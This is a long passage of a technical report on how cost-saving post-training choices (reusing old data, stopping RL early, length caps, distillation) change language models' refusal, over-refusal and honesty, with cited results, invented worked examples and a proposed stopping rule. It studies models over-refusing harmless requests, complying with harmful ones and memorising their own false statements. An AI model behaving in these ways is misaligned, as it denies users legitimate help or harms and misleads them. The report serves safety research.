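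The responses came from four sources. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the first set. For the second, the starting model answered each prompt five times before training, and the researchers kept the correct answers. For the third, the model being trained wrote new responses at the start of each epoch (a pass through the dataset). For the fourth, the model was trained with RL using GRPO and wrote new responses at every step.

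When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on the 70B model's IFEval responses, it gained 25.2 points on IFEval but lost 27.8 elsewhere. With GRPO, it gained 18.4 and lost 3.4. When trained on MMLU instead, it gained 11.1 points and lost 38.5 elsewhere with fine-tuning, while with GRPO it gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Qwen 2.5 7B lost less elsewhere after IFEval training, dropping 5.6 points with fine-tuning and 0.2 with GRPO. The table gives the average drop, in points, for the two small models.

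| Model and new task | 70B model's responses | Own responses, generated once | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Fine-tuning on a model's own responses did not prevent forgetting if the model generated them only once. In three of the six rows, it caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on the larger model's responses. Regenerating the responses every epoch worked much better. In tests with the two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, accuracy was about the same as or higher than with fine-tuning on the 70B model's responses, and there was little or no forgetting. Fine-tuning on responses saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly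 more forgetting than GRPO itself.

Chen and colleagues tested two other explanations and credit the on-policy data. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, and REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, learned less but mostly forgot as little as GRPO. Llama on IFEval was the exception in both tests. The penalty did matter there, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.7 points with REINFORCE, compared with 3.4 with GRPO. On-policy data was therefore probably not the whole explanation in the case with the 27.8-point drop.

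Chen and colleagues report the two safety sets only as part of a five-test average, in both the main text and the appendix, so none of these figures measures safety alone. An average drop of 3.4 points over five tests is 17 points in total, and one safety set could account for all of it. Equally, the 27.8-point drop could have come entirely from the other three tests. The large losses would also have been hard to miss. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 41.6% to 23.5% after fine-tuning on IFEval and to zero after fine-tuning on Countdown.

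### Forward and reverse KL

The proposed explanation depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Let P* be the ideal model for the new task and P the model in training. Fine-tuning on samples from P* minimizes the forward KL, KL(P* || P). RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model minimizes the reverse KL, KL(P || P*).

In the RL case, P* is the starting model's probability for each response multiplied by exp(reward / β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty.

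Forward KL becomes very large if P gives almost no probability to a response that is common in the data, so fine-tuning has to spread P over all the responses in the data. Reverse KL weights each response by P, so RL learns only from what the model already writes. Researchers usually expect reverse KL to cause more forgetting, because it can concentrate P on one cluster of good responses (a mode) and drop the others.

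Chen and colleagues simulated training with bell curves and found that one setup matched that expectation while another gave the opposite result. In the first, a single curve represented the starting model's old knowledge, and they trained it until it covered 90% of a new target. Forward KL lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old knowledge and reverse KL lost 0.70. In the second, the model had two curves, one for old knowledge and a spare one nearer the target. Reverse KL moved the spare curve and left the other nearly unchanged, while forward KL moved probability away from the old knowledge and lost 0.12 of the overlap. They consider the second setup more realistic because a language model has many modes. Even in that setup, training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting when they moved the target further away.

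### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, but they argue for a simpler rule, that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task's prompts, regardless of the training algorithm. They first tested this on a small network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones, a task with many equally correct ways to answer. A curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in that network, and 71% in Qwen 2.5 3B trained on mathematics, chemistry or tool use.

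Their best evidence is an experiment on the digits. They worked out which perfectly accurate set of labels was closest to the starting model and fine-tuned the network on it. The network forgot less than it did with RL. If that result carries over to language models, old responses are harmless as long as they resemble what the current model would write.

Chen and colleagues checked the rule on their two small models and found a correlation of 0.52, so a linear fit on KL explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The rule failed badly on Llama 3.2 1B. The model forgot nothing after GRPO on Countdown, where its KL was 70.6, but lost 34.6 points after fine-tuning on its own responses to MMLU, where its KL was only 39.3. They estimated KL from 100 examples, so some of the scatter is noise, but noise probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

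The two teams measured KL divergence on the new task, but forgetting happens on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on forgetting from the KL divergence on the old task's data, and argues that limiting how much a model changes on new data protects the old task only when the two kinds of data are similar. Mathematics prompts are not very similar to requests for weapons instructions, so limiting change on the former may not preserve the model's refusals of the latter.

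By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the average refusal rate on a set of prompts can change by at most √(KL / 2), where KL is the whole-response KL averaged over those prompts. A mean KL of 0.02 on harmful prompts therefore rules out a change of more than 10 percentage points. The bound does not give a similar assurance for typical fine-tuning. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness both fell as KL grew, and most runs stayed below 0.3 per token. A KL of 0.3 at the first token alone would allow the refusal rate to change by up to 39 points.

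### Learning rates and separate safety scores

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) casts doubt on the on-policy explanation. Joshi and colleagues reran the IFEval experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 128 examples per update, fine-tuning gained 22.56 points on IFEval and lost 25.92 elsewhere, close to the original result. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 32 examples per update, it gained 18.16 and lost 1.60. GRPO gained 21.39 and lost 1.97. The released training script for *Retaining by Doing* uses the higher rate, but the paper's appendix lists the lower one, so it is unclear which rate produced the published drop.

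Chen and colleagues had also tried lower learning rates, and their model forgot less but never caught up on the new task. Joshi and colleagues used smaller batches as well, which give more updates per epoch. On-policy training still had an advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where retuned fine-tuning on IFEval lost 3.88 points and GRPO lost 0.26. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that in distillation, the learning rate largely determined forgetting and on-policy responses gave no consistent benefit.

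Joshi and colleagues also publish the separate safety scores missing from the earlier paper, though for different tasks. They taught Qwen2.5-7B chemistry, tool use or US bar exam questions, using either ordinary fine-tuning on saved demonstrations or self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model writes its own response and learns from the probabilities of a slowly updated copy of itself that has the demonstration in its prompt. This took about 1.9 times as much training compute as ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the scores after training (higher is better), with settings chosen to balance learning against forgetting.

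| New task | Training responses | MMLU | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.8 | 21.5 | 77.2 | 47.9 |
| Chemistry | Saved | 71.5 | 18.0 | 75.1 | 45.4 |
| Chemistry | Model's own | 71.4 | 13.4 | 73.0 | 46.7 |
| Tool use | Saved | 71.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 42.1 |
| Tool use | Model's own | 71.5 | 15.8 | 74.3 | 47.0 |
| Bar exam | Saved | 71.6 | 10.7 | 65.2 | 39.3 |
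| Bar exam | Model's own | 71.7 | 11.8 | 70.9 | 45.4 |

For a developer deciding whether to reuse responses, the relevant comparison is between the two rows for each task. Neither approach was clearly better for refusal. Saved responses did less damage in chemistry and more in the bar exam, and the tool-use results were split. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, saved responses were worse in all three tasks, by 1.3, 4.9 and 6.1 points. The test has 467 questions, so the smallest gap could easily be due to chance. The learning rates also differ in two of the three pairs, which could explain part of the other gaps.

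MMLU scores hardly changed in any of these runs, even when WildGuardTest scores fell by 12 points. The largest drops were on tests where the model writes a free answer. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by about 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others.

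### When old preference data is better

Preference training often uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the model in training implies a probability that w wins:

σ( β × [ ln( P(w) / P_ref(w) ) − ln( P(l) / P_ref(l) ) ] ),

where P_ref is the model before DPO and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start P and P_ref are the same, so every pair begins at 0.5, and training pushes that number up.

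*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO on an existing dataset with DPO on the model's own responses, using the same automatic judge to label both. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose 9.5 points with its own responses and 3.1 with the existing ones. Zephyr-7B gained 5.6 points with its own and 12.7 with the existing ones. Phi-2, a weaker model, lost 1.6 points with its own responses and barely changed with the existing ones.

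The order of training mattered as well. After one round on existing data, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a round on its own responses, but only 3.0 from a second round on existing data. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples of good and bad responses, and benefits from training on its own responses once they are good enough. Reusing an old dataset therefore doesn't always reduce helpfulness. Sun and colleagues did not measure refusal or honesty.

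The main safety concern with reusing old responses is that they may not cover the current model's failures. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO gives no direct signal about a response that never appears in the data, although its probability can shift along with those of similar responses that do. Suppose the rejected responses in an old safety set are blunt instructions from an older model, while the current model's failures are harmful details inside a short story. Nothing in the set directly penalizes the story. DPO also often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. If an old refusal and an old harmful answer both become less likely, other responses become more likely, and the data do not determine whether those are refusals.

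### An example of selective regeneration

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that a mix with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to around 95% of toxic prompts. In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 prompts, 5,000 are harmful. An older model wrote the responses and refused 90% of the harmful prompts, which leaves 4,500 refusals and 500 harmful answers. The current model refuses 98% of harmful prompts.

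The developer has enough compute to generate 30,000 new responses and uses them to replace the old responses with the lowest helpfulness scores. The scorer gives good scores to polite refusals of harmful requests, and also to the 500 harmful answers, because they are detailed and do what the user asked. All 30,000 replacements therefore go to ordinary prompts, which raises the average score and improves the model's ordinary answers but leaves every response to a harmful prompt unchanged.

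Fine-tuning pushes the model towards each saved response in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gives it. For simplicity, this example treats the harmful prompts as interchangeable and considers only whether the model refuses or complies. The model starts out complying 2% of the time, so each of the 500 harmful answers pushes towards complying by 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, for a total of 490. Each of the 4,500 refusals pushes the other way by 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, for a total of 90. The net push towards complying is 400, and it reaches zero only when the model complies 10% of the time, matching the saved responses. Refusal therefore falls from 98% to 90%. If the current model had regenerated all 5,000 responses, there would be 100 harmful answers and 4,900 refusals. Each group would push by 98, so the refusal rate would not change.

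A safety filter that deletes the 500 harmful answers removes this problem, but the wording of the remaining old refusals can still conflict with the current model's. Suppose the old refusals open with "I'm sorry", to which the current model gives a probability of 0.05. The training loss on that opening is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, compared with about 0.1 for an opening with a probability of 0.9. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens like these, where the model confidently predicts something other than the training label, and nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks by ignoring them. The conflict would also occur in the first few tokens, which in many models determine whether the response is a refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) treats stock refusals as outliers among training responses and generates answers that explain the harm instead. Regenerating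 everything except the refusals would make the refusals stand out more.

### Selecting by score, age or category

The table applies four selection rules to the same invented dataset. The figures are arithmetic, not measurements.

| What the developer regenerates | New responses to harmful prompts | Harmful answers in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 lowest helpfulness scores | 0 | 500 (10%) |
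| 30,000 oldest responses, if age is unrelated to topic | 1,500 | 380 (7.6%) |
| All 5,000 harmful prompts, then the 25,000 lowest scores | 5,000 | 100 (2%) |
| All 100,000 | 5,000 | 100 (2%) |

If developers select responses to replace by score, the result depends on how the scorer rates refusals. If it gives them low scores for being unhelpful, the rule replaces the 4,500 refusals first and keeps the 500 harmful answers. Selecting by age avoids that bias, but developers tend to collect safety data in batches, so an age limit could replace all of it or none. Age also doesn't reliably show how much behaviour has changed.

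Choosing by category which responses to regenerate protects refusal behavior in this example and uses only a sixth of the budget. It depends on good labels, though, and the category should include not only harmful requests but also harmless ones that look dangerous, which teach the model what not to refuse, and questions the model may be unable to answer. Reusing an old "I don't know" for such a question teaches the current model to withhold something it may now know, and reusing an old confident answer can teach it to guess.

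A developer could also choose which responses to regenerate by measuring how unlikely each old response is under the current model. This takes little compute because the model does not generate any text. Averaging over all tokens would hide a conflict in the opening words, so the developer should score the first few tokens separately, within each category.

A limited search found no experiment that regenerated part of a dataset, compared the result with full regeneration, and measured refusal or honesty, though such experiments may exist. The closest result comes from *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. The training data combined about 32,000 refusals written by the model itself with 5,000 harmless prompts and responses from an external dataset. The paper then replaced the external responses with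 the model's own and left the refusals unchanged. On XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. With a different set of refusals, it fell from 25.2% to 4.4%. The rate of unsafe responses rose modestly on broader tests.

This suggests that the source of the harmless responses affects refusal even when the refusals stay the same. The comparison does not isolate that effect, because the new responses also had to pass an automatic check that was not applied to the external ones. Over-refusal differed by up to 8 points between random seeds in other runs, so the 10-point fall is weaker evidence than the 21-point one. The training was also unusual in that, for harmless prompts, it kept the model's probabilities close to the original model's at each token of the saved responses instead of teaching the model to imitate them.

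Penalizing KL divergence on old responses also saves compute, because it reuses the text without training the model to copy it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that penalizing KL divergence on earlier data prevented forgetting better than ordinary training on the same data. On harmful prompts, the penalty would preserve the current model's refusals but not improve them. It may work less well on text that the current model would never write.

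Regenerating only the safety data can also work. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has a model write its own safety responses once, using an instruction that encourages refusal, and keeps those that a guard model accepts. According to figures quoted by López-Ávila and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's average rate of unsafe responses on three benchmarks fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, with over-refusal at 1.2%.

The filter in this method can remove the hardest prompts without anyone noticing. When López-Ávila and colleagues gave the model one attempt per prompt, it failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Dropping those prompts would have left the model with no training examples of the requests it was worst at refusing. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 79. An auditor should ask, for each category of prompt, which model wrote the responses, how many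 are new, and what the developer did with the prompts that failed the filter.

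## Ending reinforcement learning early or capping response length

Engineers use the word "truncation" for three ways of saving compute in RL. The first is to make fewer updates, so the model misses whatever it would have learned late in the run. The second is to lower the cap on response length or penalize long reasoning, which reduces the compute per rollout but changes which responses earn a reward. The third is to drop or shrink a late safety stage, which removes examples that the other stages may not include.

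### Why the same stopping step can help or harm

Stopping reinforcement learning early skips the last part of the run, so the effect on safety depends on what that part would have taught. In a hypothetical example, two developers start from the same model and each plan 1,000 updates. Developer A trains on mathematics for 600 updates and then on safety for 400. Developer B trains on safety for 200 updates and then on mathematics for 800. Stopping early would first cut into Developer A's safety training and Developer B's mathematics training.

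| Step | A: refusal rate | A: mathematics | B: refusal rate | B: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 60 | 85 | 60 |
| 200 | 80 | 72 | 96 | 60 |
| 400 | 75 | 78 | 94 | 72 |
| 600 | 72 | 80 | 91 | 79 |
| 800 | 90 | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

Both mathematics scores level off around step 600, so both developers consider stopping there, but those scores don't show how stopping would affect refusals. A's model would score 23 points lower on refusals than after the full run, because its safety stage would not have started. B's model would score 10 points higher than after the full run, because mathematics training was eroding its refusals.

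Safety can also improve late without anyone having planned it, as it did in Olmo 3 Think 32B after step 750.

### Where recent models put safety training

DeepSeek-R1's training resembles developer A's plan. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes a second RL stage for that model, with a safety scorer trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason about safety policies during supervised fine-tuning and then went through RL with a judge that takes safety into account. Ending GPT-OSS-20B's RL early would therefore cut both capability and safety training. Qwen3-8B had no RL of its own and learned from a larger model.

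Some developers train safety in parallel with other skills. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model made from two teachers, one trained for coding and other agent tasks and one for safety and general alignment. A final round of on-policy distillation merged them. Shortening the agent teacher's four-week RL run would not have removed any safety examples.

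During the alignment teacher's RL, where safety tasks had a fixed 5% share, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During merging, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the two stages together raised refusal of harmful requests by about 3.5% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by about 1.6%. Reflection saw the same pattern in earlier versions of the model. Ending the teacher's RL early would probably have led to fewer refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while ending the merge early would probably have led to more of both.

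### Safety measured across checkpoints

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve published versions of Olmo 3 7B on two sets of harmful prompts. Each version answered each prompt once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
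| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after RL | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The Instruct model was safest before preference training and RL, so stopping before those stages would have made it safer but less capable. The Think model's safety hardly changed between fine-tuning and RL, rising slightly on one test and falling slightly on the other. Neither result matches the large safety gain late in training for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which had a different safety evaluation and a much longer RL run.

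The training data can matter more than the amount of RL. The Olmo team also applied RL directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model in separate runs, each on a different kind of task. The base model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 39.0%. It was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 35.1% after mathematics and 55.7% after general tasks.

Researchers have tracked honesty over the course of single training runs. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. After standard RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the rate reached 85%. This model's accuracy on GSM8K,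 a set of school mathematics problems, was 85%, compared with 90% after standard RL.

Honesty often levelled off within 50 steps in the two instruction-tuned models, but took 100 to 150 steps in the base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Stopping at step 50 would have kept most of the gain in the instruction-tuned models but lost much of it in the base model.

RL on factual questions can also teach a model its own mistakes, because a correct final answer earns a reward for the whole response, including any false statements in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, collected such statements from six models during RL and used multiple-choice questions to test recall of them at eight checkpoints. Average recall rose by 4.83 points after the update that rewarded the statement, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside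 the training set. Recall rose almost as much when the model had retracted the statement in the same response. The models also became 7.23% less likely to abstain. A shorter run would reward fewer false statements, but Atmakuru and Goyal did not compare run lengths. Their test also used multiple-choice questions, and choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted.

The evidence on refusal of harmful requests is more reassuring. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared models before and after RL with automatically checked answers and found almost no average change in harmfulness across model sizes and tasks, while supervised fine-tuning increased it. *IntentionReasoner* (2025), which trained a model to screen and rewrite risky requests, found that RL slightly raised jailbreak success at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and made little difference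 at 7 billion. The same kind of RL may therefore affect refusing harmful requests and admitting ignorance differently, so developers should track both. A limited search found no study that followed sycophancy across the checkpoints of one run.

### Dropping or shrinking a late safety stage

A short safety stage can greatly improve how a model handles both harmful and harmless prompts. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) used RL to reward refusals of harmful prompts and penalise refusals of harmless ones. In under 200 steps, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers to WildGuardTest prompts fell from 31.6% to 6.4%, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking questions it answered rose from 88.9% to 91.3%. Skipping such a stage would save little compute and lose both improvements.

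Shortening reinforcement learning may worsen over-refusal more than it weakens refusal of harmful requests. When Zhang and colleagues trained a base model with the safety reward alone, it learned to recognise harmful requests early, while its over-refusal rate kept falling as training continued. A developer who tracked only the attack success rate might therefore stop too soon.

Developers might skip a safety stage for fear that it will reduce capability, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In the *AlphaAlign* experiments, Llama 3.2 3B lost 8.3 points on GSM8K, while the two instruction-tuned Qwen models gained. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that safety RL moved a reasoning model's GPQA score only from 49.24 to 49.68, while safety fine-tuning lowered it to 47.54.

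The number of prompts is a poor guide to what a safety stage achieves. Latif and colleagues tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer after its main training. Their method makes random changes to the weights and moves the model towards the changes that score best. With 30 prompts, it cut the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, and accuracy on 200 mathematics problems went from 93.0% to 92.5%. GRPO with 1,000 prompts and the same reward left the unsafe rate at 15.2% and lowered mathematics accuracy to 88.0%, so a model can go through a safety stage without becoming much safer. They ran each method once, with different budgets, so the results don't show that one algorithm is better.

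A developer can also shrink the RL stage by removing prompts the model already handles. Reflection did this to focus RL on unsolved cases. But the run then has no examples to correct the model if it starts failing on easy requests, so the removed prompts belong in the test set.

### How a length cap changes the reward

When a response reaches the cap before giving an answer, the trainer can score it as a failure or mask the whole response. For example, suppose the model writes eight responses to a harmful request disguised as an innocent one. Four work through the request at length and would end in a refusal, but the cap cuts them off. Two refuse quickly, and two quickly give a harmful answer. A refusal earns a reward of 1 and a harmful answer earns 0. The table shows the weight of each response in the GRPO update.

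| Responses | No cap | Unfinished counts as failure | Unfinished masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four careful refusals | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Two quick refusals | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| Two quick harmful answers | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

Scoring unfinished responses as failures gives careful checking that runs over the length limit the same penalty as a harmful answer. The model learns to refuse quickly when a harmful request looks harmless, and the same scoring would favour quick compliance when a harmless request looks dangerous. Across both kinds of prompt, the model learns to judge requests by how they look.

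Masking neither penalises nor rewards careful responses, so the whole training signal comes from the quick ones. If those all earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt. The masked column uses the average reward of the four finished responses. If the trainer instead averages over all eight before masking, quick refusals get +0.75 and harmful answers only −0.25.

Masking also shifts the mix of training data away from hard prompts. If ambiguous safety prompts produce 5% of the rollouts, and the cap cuts off half of those but only a tenth of the rest, safety prompts make up 2.8% of the unmasked data. This calculation uses assumed numbers, and a limited search found no experiment on how masking affects refusal.

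A length penalty works more gradually, by subtracting a little from the reward for each extra token. If checking a request carefully raises the chance of a correct decision from 80% to 90%, it adds 0.1 to the expected reward. A penalty of 0.15 for the extra tokens would outweigh that gain, so checking would lower the expected reward overall.

Studies of length limits in training often measure only accuracy. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained with caps of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens learned different reasoning patterns, and that responses were longer and more varied under the looser cap. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) notes that under some length penalties, accuracy collapses once responses become too short for the model to solve the problem. Neither result shows how the models would respond to a harmful request.

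### Short reasoning and safety

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested safety in models with shortened reasoning. One method, L1, uses RL to train a model to keep its reasoning to a requested length. On Qwen3-8B, L1 lowered the rate of safe responses to HarmBench's harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8% and raised the share of harmful tasks the model completed with tools from 55.5% to 61.7%. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test rose from 65.9% to 68.2%, so a developer who checked only that test would have seen an improvement. On DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1 hardly changed the HarmBench score, but the share of unanswerable questions the model recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6%.

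Shorter responses probably don't explain all of the safety loss from L1. TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning, shortened Qwen3-8B's HarmBench responses more than L1 did but lowered safety by only 3.5 points. Preference training on concise answers cut another model's responses from 1,378 tokens to 376 and raised its safety score from 71.5% to 82.2%. None of the comparison models had equivalent RL without the length target, so the losses from L1 could also come from the additional training itself.

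Experiments that limit reasoning only when the model is used avoid that problem, but their results conflict. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) capped the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models at lengths from 1,024 tokens down to zero. The attack success rate on StrongReject, a jailbreak test, fell as the cap tightened. Similarly, Latif and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 points across the four model sizes they tested, although the smallest increase could be chance.

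Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, found the reverse. They gave L1 models additional RL with a safety reward and target lengths of up to 4,000 tokens. After this training, safety on 60 StrongReject prompts rose as the reasoning budget increased from 512 to 3,600 tokens. This may be because longer reasoning helps only when training has taught the model to use it to consider safety.

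Yamaguchi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They took prompts where the outcome depended on the model's reasoning and regenerated responses from successive points in that reasoning. In a distilled DeepSeek model without documented safety training of its own, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. On one request about identity theft, the model almost always complied if it opened by trying to work out how someone might do it, and always refused if it opened by noting that someone was asking. In GPT-OSS-20B, which had learned to reason about safety policies, the decision formed more gradually. A tight cap on response length would probably do more harm to a model of that kind.

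Length limits can also distort the safety test. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%. An auditor should ask for the share of unfinished responses in both training and testing, with safety prompts reported separately.

### A stopping rule with safety curves

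Developers already use stopping rules that protect capability. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which used RL to reduce hallucination, stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any utility benchmark. The rule below adds similar protection for safety. It assumes the model is tested every 50 steps on four fixed sets of 500 prompts each: harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that look dangerous, and unanswerable questions.

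1. If a safety stage is still to come, a shorter capability stage is acceptable, but the safety stage must run.
2. Once the reward on held-out tasks has been flat for three tests, compare each safety score's average over the last three tests with its average over the three before. Continue if any has improved by more than 3 points.
3. After the last safety stage, if any safety score is more than 5 points below its best three-test average twice in a row, stop and return to the last checkpoint before the fall, even if the reward is still rising.

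In the made-up example, A would have to run the safety stage. B would stop at step 700 and go back to the model from step 600.

The margins allow for chance differences. With 500 prompts and a refusal rate of 90%, two equally safe checkpoints can easily differ by 3 or 4 points if their errors are independent. Requiring a second test is also sensible because repeated evaluations can disagree. When Latif and colleagues tested the same saved models twice with matching recorded settings, the GRPO model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original model's in one test and 5.5 points below it in the other.

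A sudden drop in response length is a useful extra warning. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the average response fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 in 58 steps during a run that rewarded bare answers, and length fell before accuracy did. That experiment measured only mathematics, but a similar drop on safety prompts would justify an extra test.

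Testing adds little compute to a run. Over 1,000 steps, 21 tests of 2,000 prompts produce 42,000 responses, about 4% as many as the run itself generates at 1,024 rollouts per step, though the responses must also be graded. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains agents to intervene before a harmful action, followed a similar schedule, measuring attack success and utility every 10 steps on 750 test episodes. Under standard GRPO, utility rose while the model became worse at preventing attacks, which the reward alone might not have revealed. Waiting to confirm that a safety score is flat takes more compute than the tests themselves, because three more tests require another 150 steps of training, or 15% of a 1,000-step run.

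The rule can still miss slow gains. In the first 750 steps of the Olmo 3 Think 32B run, safety rose by only about 0.7 points per 150 steps, assuming a steady gain. The rule would have counted that as flat and missed the much larger gain that followed. Only a full-length run can reveal such a gain, so a developer should complete one at a smaller scale before shortening the large run. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, 200 steps took about 70 GPU-hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with about 150 for models of 7 or 8 billion. But when a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable, the small model, a mathematics specialist, learned to say "I don't know" to only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, while Qwen2.5-7B reached 81%. The trial model should therefore be from the same family as the large one, and as large as the budget allows.

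## Distilling a larger or stronger model

A developer can skip most of a small model's RL by training the small model (the student) to imitate a larger one that has already been through RL (the teacher). The student's safety depends on how the teacher behaves, which prompts the developer chooses, and how much of the teacher's output the student is trained on.

### What each form of distillation transfers

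The simplest form of distillation fine-tunes the student on the teacher's written responses. This needs only text, so it works with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, using about 800,000 samples written by DeepSeek-R1 and no RL.

A student can also learn from the teacher's output probabilities. At each position in a text, training brings the student's probabilities for all possible next tokens closer to the teacher's, usually by minimizing the forward KL divergence. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and the method is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer.

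In on-policy distillation, the teacher supplies probabilities for responses that the student writes, and training usually minimizes the reverse KL. The teacher has to process every new response, and in asynchronous pipelines those responses can come from an earlier version of the student.

Suppose that on one kind of harmful prompt the teacher opens with a refusal 95% of the time and the student 60%. If the developer collects one teacher response to each of 100 such prompts, the student trains on about 95 refusals and five harmful answers. With output probabilities, it trains on the 95-to-5 split for every prompt, and the forward KL for the opening is 0.33. With on-policy distillation, about 40 of the student's 100 responses open by complying. The student gives that opening eight times the teacher's probability, so training strongly reduces its probability. The reverse KL is 0.56.

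On-policy distillation also trains the student on what it writes after making a mistake. This may help less with refusal than with mathematics, because many safety-trained models continue a harmful answer once it has begun. A teacher that does this would correct the start of the student's harmful answer but little of the rest.

### Training prompts with few refusals

None of these methods shows the student how the teacher handles requests that are missing from the prompts. If the prompts are all mathematics and coding, the teacher's responses contain no refusals for the student to copy, even though the teacher may refuse every request for help with a weapon. The teacher's output probabilities don't help much either, because a refusal is extremely unlikely at every position in a solution to an equation.

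Distillation on harmless tasks alone doesn't teach a base model to refuse, and it can make a student that already refuses do so less often. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that such distillation made safety-trained students from several model families better at the tasks but more likely to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text placed around each user message, made this safety loss worse. All the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the size of the safety loss could differ when a developer trains the whole model.

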